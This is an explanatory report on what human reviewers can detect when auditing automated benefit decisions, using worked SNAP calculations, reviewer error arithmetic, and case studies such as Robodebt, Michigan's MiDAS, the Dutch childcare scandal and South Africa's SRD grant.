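# What human reviewers need to audit automated decisions: outputs, explanations and access to the derivation

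## What does a reviewer of an automated decision check, and what can the reviewer be shown?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or recommends to an official. Benefits agencies use such software to calculate awards and select cases for investigation, and insurers use it to process claims. The output is the software's result, such as an award, a denial, a debt, a score or a flag. People review some of these outputs, and what they can find depends partly on what else the agency or insurer shows them.

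The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food benefit still often called food stamps, illustrates the whole arrangement. Roughly 36 million people receive it. States run it, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees it, and federal rules fix each household's amount to the dollar, so errors are fairly well defined. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* lists Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia among the states that have bought AI to analyse cases and flag problems. Their motive is largely financial, because under a recent federal law most states with a payment error rate of 6% or above will eventually have to pay between 5% and 15% of the benefits themselves. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes the systems that states are buying as untested.

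A rule engine is one kind of decision software. It applies written rules step by step. For example, it might look up the maximum for a household of two, subtract a deduction and multiply the result by a percentage. Anyone with the rulebook and the same facts can repeat the calculation by hand.

A scoring model is a statistical or machine-learning model that turns facts about a person into a number. According to a press release from its supplier SAS (2026), Nevada gets a monthly risk score for the benefit determinations most likely to be wrong, and its staff can start with the riskiest. The model learns from data which cases are risky, rather than following a written rule.

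A language model is software trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. It can read a case file and draft a recommendation or a letter. It will also write out reasons if asked, but those reasons are also output and may not describe what produced the recommendation.

### Who reviews

The first reviewer is the official who signs the decision before it is issued. USDA guidance explains that, in SNAP, federal law reserves decisions about eligibility and benefit levels for employees whom the state hired under a merit system. So in Georgia, according to USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a bot fills in certain renewal applications and flags mismatches, and a merit employee then reviews and certifies the case. But Illinois lets a bot process a household's periodic report by itself when nothing has changed, and USDA's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) told states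 that they could apply to test using other staff for certification work.

If the household disputes the amount, an appeal officer inside the agency reviews it, followed in many systems by a tribunal. When they have full powers, both carry out merits review. Australia's Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) defines this as a process in which someone other than the original decision-maker takes a fresh look at the facts, law and policy and settles on the "correct and preferable" decision.

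Auditors, by contrast, measure how often the agency gets awards wrong. States re-check about 50,000 SNAP cases a year, and USDA re-reviews about half of them. Besides reading the file, these auditors interview the household again and verify its circumstances through other sources. Their findings are used to calculate the payment error rate. *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), from APHSA, an association that represents state agencies, explains that the rate compares what a household received with what it should have received. The rate leaves out people whom a state wrongly turned away, and the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) points out that a separate measure covers them.

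### Two questions that come apart

A reviewer can check whether the result is correct and whether the agency reached it properly. Reviewers often confuse these questions, but some institutions exist to answer only one of them. In merits review, the reviewer seeks the correct result. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* explains that judicial review in England and Wales concerns how a public body made its decision. The court won't substitute its own view of the right answer, and the body may lawfully reach the same conclusion again.

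An invented letter shows how each question can get a yes while the other gets a no. It awards a household of two, a mother and her son, $214 a month. They live on $1,377 a month in unemployment benefit. USDA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Cost-of-Living Adjustments* (2026) sets a standard deduction of $217 and a maximum benefit of $562 for two people in the 48 contiguous states. The rules expect a household to put 30% of its net income towards food, so:

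- net income: 1,377 − 217 = 1,160
- expected contribution: 0.30 × 1,160 = 348
- benefit: 562 − 348 = 214

Suppose the software had misread the income as $1,369 and had also still used the previous year's deduction, which USDA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Maximum Allotments and Deductions* lists as $209. Then 1,369 − 209 is again 1,160, and the amount in the letter is again $214. That amount is correct only because the two mistakes cancel, and they probably would not cancel for the next household.

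Suppose the software read everything accurately and used the current tables, and a caseworker asked about housing costs, but the mother forgot to mention her $700 rent. The agency also deducts the part of housing costs that exceeds half of the income left after other deductions (here, $580), up to a cap. With the rent on file, her net income would have been $1,040 and her benefit $250. Nobody at the agency acted improperly, but her award is $36 a month less than a household with that rent is entitled to.

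SNAP's statistics have mixed the question of whether a result was correct with the question of whether procedure was followed. *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, describes a change in fiscal 2022. Federal policy began to count the entire benefit as an overpayment if the case record lacked, say, a signature, even when the household qualified and had received the right amount. Before that, auditors first checked whether the award itself was correct. USDA keeps a separate error rate for denials and terminations, which covers both accuracy and procedure. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* put it at 44.5% for fiscal 2023, although only 17% of the actions were inaccurate. Unclear notices, missed deadlines and faulty procedure made up much of the rest. Even the 17% does not measure how many results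 were wrong, since, as the Center notes, the auditors of denials do not fully re-examine whether the household was ineligible.

### Four errors behind one number

The letter could read $214 for any of the following reasons. Each row is a separate version of the household, with one thing wrong.

| Error | How the software arrives at $214 | Benefit under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | It holds an income of $1,377; the payment slip in the file shows $1,277 | $244 |
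| Wrong rule | It holds the true income, $1,369, but subtracts last year's $209 | $216 |
| Arithmetic slip | It holds the true income, $1,277, and the right deduction, but carries $1,160 forward instead of $1,060 | $244 |
| Missing fact | It handles an income of $1,377 correctly, but nobody has recorded the $700 rent | $250 |

(Software seldom subtracts wrongly. A slip of this sort is likelier where a worker types in a figure from a side calculation, or where one program hands a number to another.)

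### Five levels of access

In output-only review, the reviewer sees the output but not the reasons for it or the steps that led to it. Here the output is $214 a month for two people. That amount lies between the $25 minimum and the $562 maximum, so it looks plausible, and the reviewer misses all four errors. The reviewer has little else to judge by, so the danger at this level is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output because the software produced it.

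A reviewer who has the output and the case file (the facts and documents about the person) can decide the case again from scratch. The payment slip for $1,277 leads to an award of $244, so the reviewer knows that $214 is wrong. Deciding again catches the wrong fact, the arithmetic slip and, if the reviewer has this year's table, the wrong rule, but it doesn't show which error occurred. The wrong fact and the arithmetic slip both produce a $30 shortfall. A $2 discrepancy from the old deduction might pass for rounding, though the same deduction would affect every other award the software made that month. Deciding again also works only where verifiability is high, meaning that a reviewer can readily establish from the available material whether the output is correct. This is true of a benefit formula, which has one answer, but not of a fraud-risk score of 0.73, which the reviewer has no way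 to recompute.

An explanation is a statement, written for a reader, of why the output came about, and it may be incomplete or inaccurate. If the letter adds, "We counted income of $1,377 and allowed the standard deduction," the mother, who knows that she gets $1,277, can spot the wrong income without any file. She can't tell that the deduction is out of date, because the sentence gives no figure for it. A fuller explanation would give the figure, but its usefulness would depend on its faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what actually determined the output. An agency could easily change the figure in its letters to $217 and forget to update the table used in the calculation.

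Explanations of automated decisions may be inaccurate. Sunny (2025), a thesis on California's branch of SNAP, argues that the explanations generated by automated eligibility systems often fail to reflect the legal rules that authorise the decision. According to USDA figures for fiscal 2023, 18% of notices to households were inaccurate, though this covers denials and terminations generally, not just automated ones. The problem is harder with scoring models, because the usual techniques build an explanation afterwards from outside the model. Tech Policy Press warns that these explanations only approximate how the model works and become less reliable as it grows more complex.

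The derivation is the set of inputs, rules or model, and intermediate steps that produced the output. A derivation record is an account of it stored when the decision was made. For the letter, the record might have half a dozen lines: income, deduction and the year of its table, net income, 30% of net income, the maximum, and the benefit. A reviewer could find the wrong rule by comparing "209" with the current table, and the arithmetic slip by reading "1,277 − 217 = 1,160". To find the wrong fact, the reviewer would still need the case file, because the record would show the $1,377 that the software used. The missing rent would appear at most as a blank or a zero, which may prompt someone to ask about it.

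*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes the same advantage outside benefits decisions, in the labelling of training data for language models. A reader who disagrees with a result can identify the specific input, rule condition or ranking they dispute. The paper did not measure whether this helps human auditors detect more errors.

A record can also be false. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) ran an automatic format check on 164 variants of synthetic decision records, each with a single planted defect. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and none of the others, and it accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were all empty. Brandes chose the defects, so we can infer little about real agencies from these results. Regardless of the results, no check on the record alone can establish that it describes what happened.

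A reviewer can partly check this by running the system. In a replay, the reviewer runs the same version on the same inputs to see whether the result is $214 again. In a counterfactual test, the reviewer changes one input and watches the output. Entering $1,277 gives $244, and entering the rent gives $250. A test can also reveal the old deduction without a look inside the software. A household with $215 of income should get the full $562, because the $217 deduction reduces its income to zero, but a system that still subtracts $209 will pay $560. For a scoring model, tests of this kind may be the most that a reviewer can do. The reviewer has to know the right answer, however, since a replay gives the same result whether the rule is right or wrong.

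Reading, recomputing and testing are all forms of access to the derivation. None of them gives the reviewer a fact that never entered the system, which is why the SNAP auditors' second interview matters so much.

### The dispute

Lawmakers have mostly relied on explanations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the European Union's data protection regulation, which requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", US credit law, which requires specific reasons for a refusal, and a Colorado statute due to take effect in January 2027. The case for explanations is stronger than their critics tend to admit. An explanation is short, and it reaches the person the decision is about, who knows the facts of her own life. In the example above, a single sentence was enough to expose the wrong income.

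Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that an explanation isn't enough, because "why this decision?" and "was it correct?" are different questions. On this view, a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 can't verify the score, compare it with other people's or test what would change it. Stewart coded 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved disputes, claimants with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without in 1 of 11. All four claimants who had detailed explanations but no such access lost.

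These figures are weak evidence. One person did the coding, and strong cases may be more likely both to win access and to succeed; Stewart says the pattern isn't causal. The figures also don't show that claimants need the derivation, because they succeeded in 56 of 58 resolved cases with "partial" access, where they had outputs or aggregate patterns but not the inputs or the logic. Comparing many people's results may have contributed much to their success.

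USDA has asked for something closer to access to the derivation, at least in writing. USDA (2024) wanted benefit systems to allow an audit of the logic behind an individual decision so that people hearing appeals could assess it. The department's 2025 automation memo requires states seeking approval for AI to summarise how they will audit individual actions when someone appeals. Scholars of "reviewability" also propose keeping records of the whole process around the decision.

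Some more pessimistic writers think that neither remedy makes the review of individual cases effective. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that an agency with enough people to review each decision until they could justify it as their own wouldn't need the automation. A Michigan official told state senators that an AI tool had read 17,500 cases in three months, far more than a person or a team could manage in a year (Michigan Public, *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, 2026). Clyde also points to power, since the software and its owners determine which cases a reviewer sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) similarly observes that oversight in public services depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, though it did not test how well reviewers perform.

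The argument from scale is strongest when reviewers have only the case file, because they then have to do the whole job again. Reading half a dozen lines of a derivation record should take less time, and a reviewer who finds that one award used last year's deduction has found the same error in all of them. The argument from power is harder to answer, because even a reviewer with perfect access can't correct a case that never reaches them.

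## How many errors can a reviewer find from the output alone?

A reviewer can usually find few errors from the output alone, because a wrong output tends to look like a right one, as the $214 award did. An output is evidence of error only to the extent that wrong decisions produce it more often than right ones do. An award above the maximum for the household's size would be such evidence, but software can block impossible amounts, so a reviewer mostly sees plausible ones. A denial reveals even less, since a wrong denial looks the same as a correct one.

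### The arithmetic of rejecting outputs

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs rejected. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%.

Suppose that software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who sees only the outputs rejects 47% of the wrong ones and 39% of the right ones. (These rates come from lay participants who judged a language model's answers to hard science and maths problems in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They are illustrative, and a caseworker's rates could be quite different.)

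| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| Right outputs | 351 | 549 | 900 |
| Total | 398 | 602 | 1,000 |

The reviewer catches 47 errors, misses 53 and wrongly flags 351 correct decisions. About 12% of the 398 flagged decisions are wrong, compared with 10% of all decisions. Of the 602 decisions the reviewer accepts, 53 (8.8%) are still wrong, which is only slightly below the original error rate. Picking 398 decisions at random would have caught about 40 errors, so reading the outputs caught about seven more.

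The share of rejections that are justified depends heavily on how common errors are. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and with that mix about 55% of rejections would be justified. A rejection multiplies the odds of an error by 47/39, or about 1.2, whatever the error rate. If only one answer in ten were wrong, about 12% of rejections would be justified.

An agency might respond by telling its reviewers to be more suspicious. To see why this would do little, it helps to separate how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) from how much evidence the reviewer wants before rejecting one (the threshold). The distinction comes from signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose as a framework for studying how people oversee AI. The usual measure of sensitivity is

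d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the reviewer above, d′ is −0.08 − (−0.28), or about 0.2. Pure guessing gives 0, and a reviewer who caught 90% of errors with a 10% false-alarm rate would have a d′ of about 2.6.

If d′ stays at 0.2 but the reviewer becomes suspicious enough to catch 90 of the 100 errors, then in the standard version of the model they will also reject about 86% of the correct decisions, or some 770 of them. About 10% of the flagged decisions will be wrong, which is about what random flagging would produce. Being more suspicious only lowers the reviewer's threshold for rejecting a decision. To raise d′, the reviewer needs information that differs between right and wrong cases, and the output contains very little of it.

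Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a reviewer finds errors. The reviewer in the example judges 596 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, while one who approved them all unread would judge 900 correctly. Similarly, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people taking advice from AI and finds that a leaning towards acceptance improves overall performance when the AI is more accurate than the person. The arithmetic is right, but a reviewer who accepts every output catches no errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that researchers who measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI can't tell whether a design has shifted people's thresholds. An agency that reports only how often its reviewers agree with the software has the same problem.

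### What a reviewer can bring to the output

Some outputs are easy to check because the reviewer already knows the answer. When participants in the same experiment said they knew the answer to a problem immediately, they judged 80% of the model's answers correctly, even without an explanation. On the other problems they judged about 47% correctly, which is close to chance. The group was small (25 people saw answers without explanations), and 29% of the answers that participants accepted on problems they claimed to know were wrong, but the gap between the two kinds of problem is large.

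A case file can do the same job. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to observe this. From August 2016, workers on the county's child-welfare hotline had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to send for investigation. The model used administrative records to estimate how likely the county was to remove a child from home and how likely another report was. If the removal score reached 18, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. The fault made some database queries return zeros where the records held other values, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

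*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have produced. The workers were good at catching scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of other cases in that band. When the correct score would have made investigation mandatory, they investigated at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. Later events suggest that they had good reason to investigate the underestimated cases. Among investigated cases in the 11-to-15 band, the agency accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, but only 15% of the rest.

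Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the cases that the screen wrongly marked as mandatory, but they also declined 34% of all cases with that mark. This nine-point gap is not much wider than the eight-point gap between 47% and 39%. The gap between wrongly and correctly marked cases is somewhat wider, because the 34% includes both, and the need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged workers from declining. Below the highest band, an inflated score made little difference to their decisions.

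The software offered no explanation and did not display its inputs, but the workers had the information from the call, could open the records that the model was supposed to use, and had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues regard access to the records as a key factor. They suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed the glitch, or might have led workers to stop reading the original records. Their study was retrospective, so it could not separate these influences.

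It also doesn't show that anyone noticed a wrong score. A worker who judged each call on its merits and gave the score little weight would have produced much the same pattern. That is fine for the family in question, but a worker who never notices the fault can't report it, so it goes on affecting other families. Independent knowledge of a case can therefore replace an explanation for deciding that case well, but it is less clearly a replacement for finding out what is wrong with the software.

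Later field evidence also supports this, though less directly. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. The teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for some randomly chosen families. They got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low, but they knew what kinds of data went into it and had heard the current allegation, which the algorithm did not use.

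Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams had access to the score, and a combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The teams didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the high-scoring ones. They seem to have used the score as a prompt to look more closely at the other information they had. They also apparently had decent grounds when they decided not to investigate children with the highest score, 20. Those children's later harm was 0.1 standard deviations above average, compared with almost 0.6 for children with the same score whom teams without access decided not to investigate (p = 0.07 for the difference).

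The trial compared decisions made with a score to decisions made without one. It included no deliberately wrong scores, so it can't show what share of errors reviewers detect. Grimon and Mills also argue that people with the algorithm would outperform the algorithm alone. Their comparison uses assumptions that favour the algorithm. Under realistic estimates of what an investigation achieves, people with the algorithm did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

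### Patterns across many outputs

Reviewers can find some faults only by looking at many outputs together. If denials double in the week after a software update, someone should check the update, even though each denial letter looks ordinary.

Stewart contrasts two American disputes over automated decisions. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup. By comparing results across applicants, the agency could show that the company's hiring software filtered out older people. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant challenged his own risk score but could not verify it, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the use of the tool. An iTutorGroup applicant who knew only of their own rejection would have been in much the same position as Loomis.

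Comparisons between groups can also show what software would do if people simply followed it. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) did this with Allegheny County's data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* and found that the screening tool on its own would have made more racially disparate decisions than the workers did. The auditor needs only the outputs and a record of each person's group, not access to the model. But the size of a disparity doesn't show how many errors there were, because the groups may differ in ways that properly affect the decision. The comparison also doesn't identify which individuals got the wrong result.

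To get an error rate, an auditor also needs the right answers for at least a sample of cases. Even then, the rate doesn't show how many individual results depend on the way the task was set up. For *Beyond accuracy*, Louise Yorke had GPT-4o, an older language model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. Measured against human coders, accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels under different set-ups. If these had been decisions about people, the choice of set-up would have changed the result for about a quarter of them while barely changing the accuracy. Agreement between set-ups didn't guarantee a correct label either, since on 191 questions all eight gave the same label and the human coders had chosen another.

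Another problem is that the "right answers" may come from people who are themselves looking at outputs. A UK testing framework that Yorke examined gives the example of a pass mark of more than 80% of sampled outputs that reviewers judge acceptable. The reviewer from the worked example would accept 61% of the outputs of a perfect system and 53% of the outputs of a system that was always wrong, so both systems would fail. A reviewer who accepted nearly everything would pass both, so the result depends at least as much on the reviewer as on the software.

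In principle an auditor who knew the reviewer's two rates could correct for this:

true error rate = (share rejected − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example this gives (39.8 − 39) ÷ (47 − 39), which is 10%, the correct error rate. But dividing by a gap of only 0.08 multiplies any chance fluctuation by 12.5. The share rejected in a sample of 1,000 will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points, so the estimated error rate will be off by about 19 points. The correction would be usable if the reviewer could tell right from wrong more reliably.

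### When a sample shows no errors

Agencies may also want reassurance from a clean sample. Suppose reviewers would spot every error, and they check n randomly chosen cases and find none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a clean sample would be below 5%. For 300 cases, the bound is 1%.

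Reviewers who detect only a share d of errors will find one in a given case with probability p × d, so the bound rises to 3/(n × d). With n = 300 and d = 0.47, the bound is about 2.1%. Reviewers would need to check about 640 cases to bring it back down to 1%.

This looks like a modest price for weak reviewers, but the formula takes for granted that someone follows up every rejection and clears the false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 39%, the output-only reviewer would reject about 117 of 300 correct decisions. The sample would count as clean only after 117 full re-examinations. (SNAP's quality-control auditors re-examine every active case in their sample, which avoids this stage.)

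The sample also has to be random. In Yorke's test, dropping every question on which the eight set-ups disagreed raised the main set-up's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed. Sending reviewers only "uncertain" outputs doesn't produce a random sample either, and it is hard to predict how many they will receive. The same confidence cut-off would have flagged 0.9% of outputs under one set-up and 41% under another, perhaps partly because the extracted score did not always measure confidence in the final label.

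The hardest quantity to estimate is d. An agency could estimate it by slipping cases with known errors into the sample and counting how many its reviewers catch. It would need to do this separately for different kinds of error, since an average can hide a kind that reviewers almost never catch. For example, nothing in a $214 award shows that the $700 rent is missing. If reviewers who see only outputs catch one in a hundred errors like that, the bound from a clean sample of 300 is 3/(300 × 0.01), or 100%, so the agency has learned nothing about how often such errors occur.

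## What happened when benefits staff and tribunals saw only the result?

Benefits agencies in several countries have issued large numbers of wrong decisions that their own staff and tribunals failed to stop. The best-known cases come from Australia, the Netherlands, South Africa and three American states. Courts or official inquiries later examined how the software had reached its results, so what reviewers saw can be compared with what was wrong. The cases are not a fair sample, because they include only systems whose errors were exposed. In some of them, missing information was not the main problem.

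### Averaged incomes in Australia and Michigan

Robodebt was a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Its software compared the annual earnings in people's tax office records with the fortnightly earnings they had declared while on benefit. If the two did not match, the department asked the person to explain. When the person didn't reply, or no longer had the payslips, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

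Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. Suppose also, to keep the sums simple, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. She was entitled to the full benefit and received it. Averaging gives a different answer:

- annual income: 13 × 2,000 = 26,000
- averaged income: 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 a fortnight
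- benefit reduction: 0.50 × (1,000 − 100) = 450 a fortnight
- claimed debt: 13 × 450 = 5,850

She owes nothing, but she gets a notice for $5,850 that doesn't mention the averaging. A man who earned $1,000 in all 26 fortnights, claimed the same benefit for 13 of them and declared none of his earnings really would owe $5,850. His notice and his annual total at the tax office would be identical to hers, so a reviewer who had only those could not tell the false debt from the real one without seeing payslips. A derivation record with the line "26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000" would not settle which debt was real, but it would show that nobody had checked what either person earned in any particular fortnight.

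Some people inside the system found the fault. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who could see how the debts arose, warned senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that year that an average did not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight, and so could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal against his decisions or change the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants had little chance of learning about them.

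The Commonwealth Ombudsman described Robodebt's averaging method in a public report in April 2017, but the government conceded that debts based on it were invalid only in November 2019, in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case. It later agreed to refund more than A$700 million. The royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023 found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. Claimants and tribunals could not see that advice, although the public could find out how the arithmetic worked for most of the time Robodebt ran.

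Michigan's unemployment agency had taken a similar shortcut. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a system called MiDAS to decide, often without any human involvement, that people had committed fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' allegation that the software spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks. Someone who earned $1,300 a week for five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks. If that person truthfully reported no earnings in the last eight, the report looked false. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as fraud. The penalty could reach four times the disputed sum.

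*The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, repeats the best-known figure, that 93% of the system's fraud flags were wrong, and adds that the state paid $20 million. The 93% comes from a review of roughly 22,000 fraud findings that the software had made alone, so it isn't an error rate for unemployment claims generally. A person whom the agency cleared of fraud might still have owed some money.

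A wider count, which *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2018, is more useful here because it separates findings by whether staff took part. Of about 40,000 findings that the software made alone, 85% were wrong. Of about 22,600 with some human involvement, 44% were wrong. The staff may have caught many errors, or they may have handled easier or better-founded cases. If they had begun with flags as bad as the fully automated ones and kept every correct flag, they would have had to reject about 86% of the wrong ones to reach a 44% error rate. Reviewers who see only the output are very unlikely to manage that, but the count doesn't record what information the staff had. Close to 10,000 wrong accusations went out after a person had taken some part in them.

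### Risk scores in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and passed those with high scores to officials for a manual check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the officials received the score without any reason for it. They could check the claim by asking the family for documents, but they had only the output to go on when reviewing the suspicion, and no way to judge whether the score rested on anything relevant.

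Not being Dutch was one of the factors that raised an applicant's risk score, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials would have discovered the effect of nationality in a minute if they could have changed that one field from "Dutch" to "not Dutch" and watched the score rise. They would have had to compare a great many families to suspect it from the scores alone.

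A high score could lead to further trouble for a family because the tax authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they had failed to prove even a small part of their childcare costs. For instance, a parent who had received €10,000 and could not show payment of a €300 contribution might have to return all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials who had seen exactly how the model worked would still have sent those demands, because the repayment rule was not in the model.

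Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, warned in 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and her memo became public only in 2020. Parents who asked for their own files received pages of blacked-out text. A parliamentary committee described the wider failure in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

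### Care formulas in Idaho and Arkansas

The correct figure for a false Robodebt notice could be worked out from payslips. In Idaho and Arkansas, software decided how much care disabled people would receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. There is no equivalent record of how many hours of help a person with cerebral palsy needs, so a wrong result is harder to recognise.

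Idaho gave adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for their care. In 2011 many of them learned that a new calculation had cut their budgets, and the state refused to disclose the formula, saying it was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued for them in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the court ordered the state to disclose it. The formula used answers from an assessment to predict a person's costs, with weights its designers had estimated from past cases. They had discarded about two-thirds of those cases because of data problems. In 2016 federal judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it violated the constitutional right to due process, and that the state had to fix it and give people a proper way to challenge their budgets.

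A derivation record for one Idaho participant would probably have looked fine, because it would have listed the answers and weights and shown a correct total. The fault was in where the weights came from. Finding it took the data behind the formula and someone who understood statistics, and a hearing officer with the record of a single case would not have had either.

In Arkansas, by contrast, some of the errors were in the software itself. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used her own judgment to set the weekly hours of home care. Under the new system, the nurse still did the assessment, but an algorithm sorted the person into a group that determined the hours. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Once legal aid lawyers, led by Kevin De Liban, could examine the system, they found that the software mishandled cerebral palsy in many cases and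 that one version did not properly account for diabetes.

A reviewer could have found errors like these with a counterfactual test, by changing the diagnosis and checking whether the hours changed. A nurse who saw only "32 hours" might well have thought it too low, but the state could have attributed that to a difference of opinion about need. The state would have had more difficulty dismissing a test that showed a diagnosis that ought to count had no effect.

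The Contrarian correctly describes the Arkansas algorithm as struck down in court but leaves out the reason. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order against the new method because the department had adopted it without adequate public notice. The court did not need to decide whether the hours were correct. Lawyers can therefore stop a faulty system without proving the fault, but the state can then adopt the same method again with better notice.

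### South Africa's automated bank check

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults of working age with too little to live on. It now pays R370 a month, and about nine million people are currently approved for it, according to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026). Applicants apply online. Software then looks for their names in government databases, such as those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, and checks with their bank how much money came in that month. If more than R624 came in, the software refuses the application.

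Commercial banks carry out the income check under contract, according to documents obtained by the investigative group Open Secrets and reported by May (2026) in *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system*. Part of the derivation is therefore outside the agency, and an official would need the bank's help to trace a refusal to a particular deposit.

The bank check counts deposits regardless of their purpose. Two lawyers who represented an outside expert group in the litigation give the example, in Daily Maverick, of an unemployed person who collects money from relatives for an aunt's funeral. If the relatives send R700, the software refuses the grant because 700 is more than 624, even though the money goes to the undertaker. The organisations that challenged the system also alleged that it counted a payment between two members of a household twice, and sometimes registered income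 when no money had arrived.

The applicant could appeal to a tribunal, but could not tell it about the funeral. The regulations barred evidence that was not submitted with the original application, and the online form had no place for an explanation. According to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026), the appeal repeated the same verification, so the funeral money would lead to the same refusal.

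Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the challengers told the court that 33% of database checks were in error and that 99% of appeals failed, which they called a "massive red flag". The High Court papers gave an earlier version of the first figure, 35%, which came from a 2021 research report estimating that the system rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That 35% is a share of eligible people, not of refusals, and the same researchers thought the share of refusals that were wrong could be far higher. The 99% would be unremarkable if nearly all appeals were hopeless, but a tribunal that allows 1% of appeals can correct at most 1% of the decisions that reach it. If the agency had wrongly refused even one appellant in ten, at least nine out of ten of those errors survived the appeal.

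The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022. Gaffley, a legal scholar, links this drop to the digital process, which in many cases treated the automated verdict as final, but the drop is weaker evidence of that link than it appears. The regulations of April 2022 did make the verdict final, but they also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 and ended all applications except online ones. Applications and approvals both fell by almost half between March and April of that year, so many people evidently never reached the automated check.

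In January 2025 Judge Twala of the High Court in Pretoria held in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) that both automated checks were unlawful. Neither side disputed that the databases were out of date, and he thought it absurd to expect destitute applicants to correct the government's own records. He also disagreed with the National Treasury, which had argued that no other method could prove income as reliably as the bank check and that without it the state would end up paying almost everyone. He defined income as money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes the R700 for the funeral.

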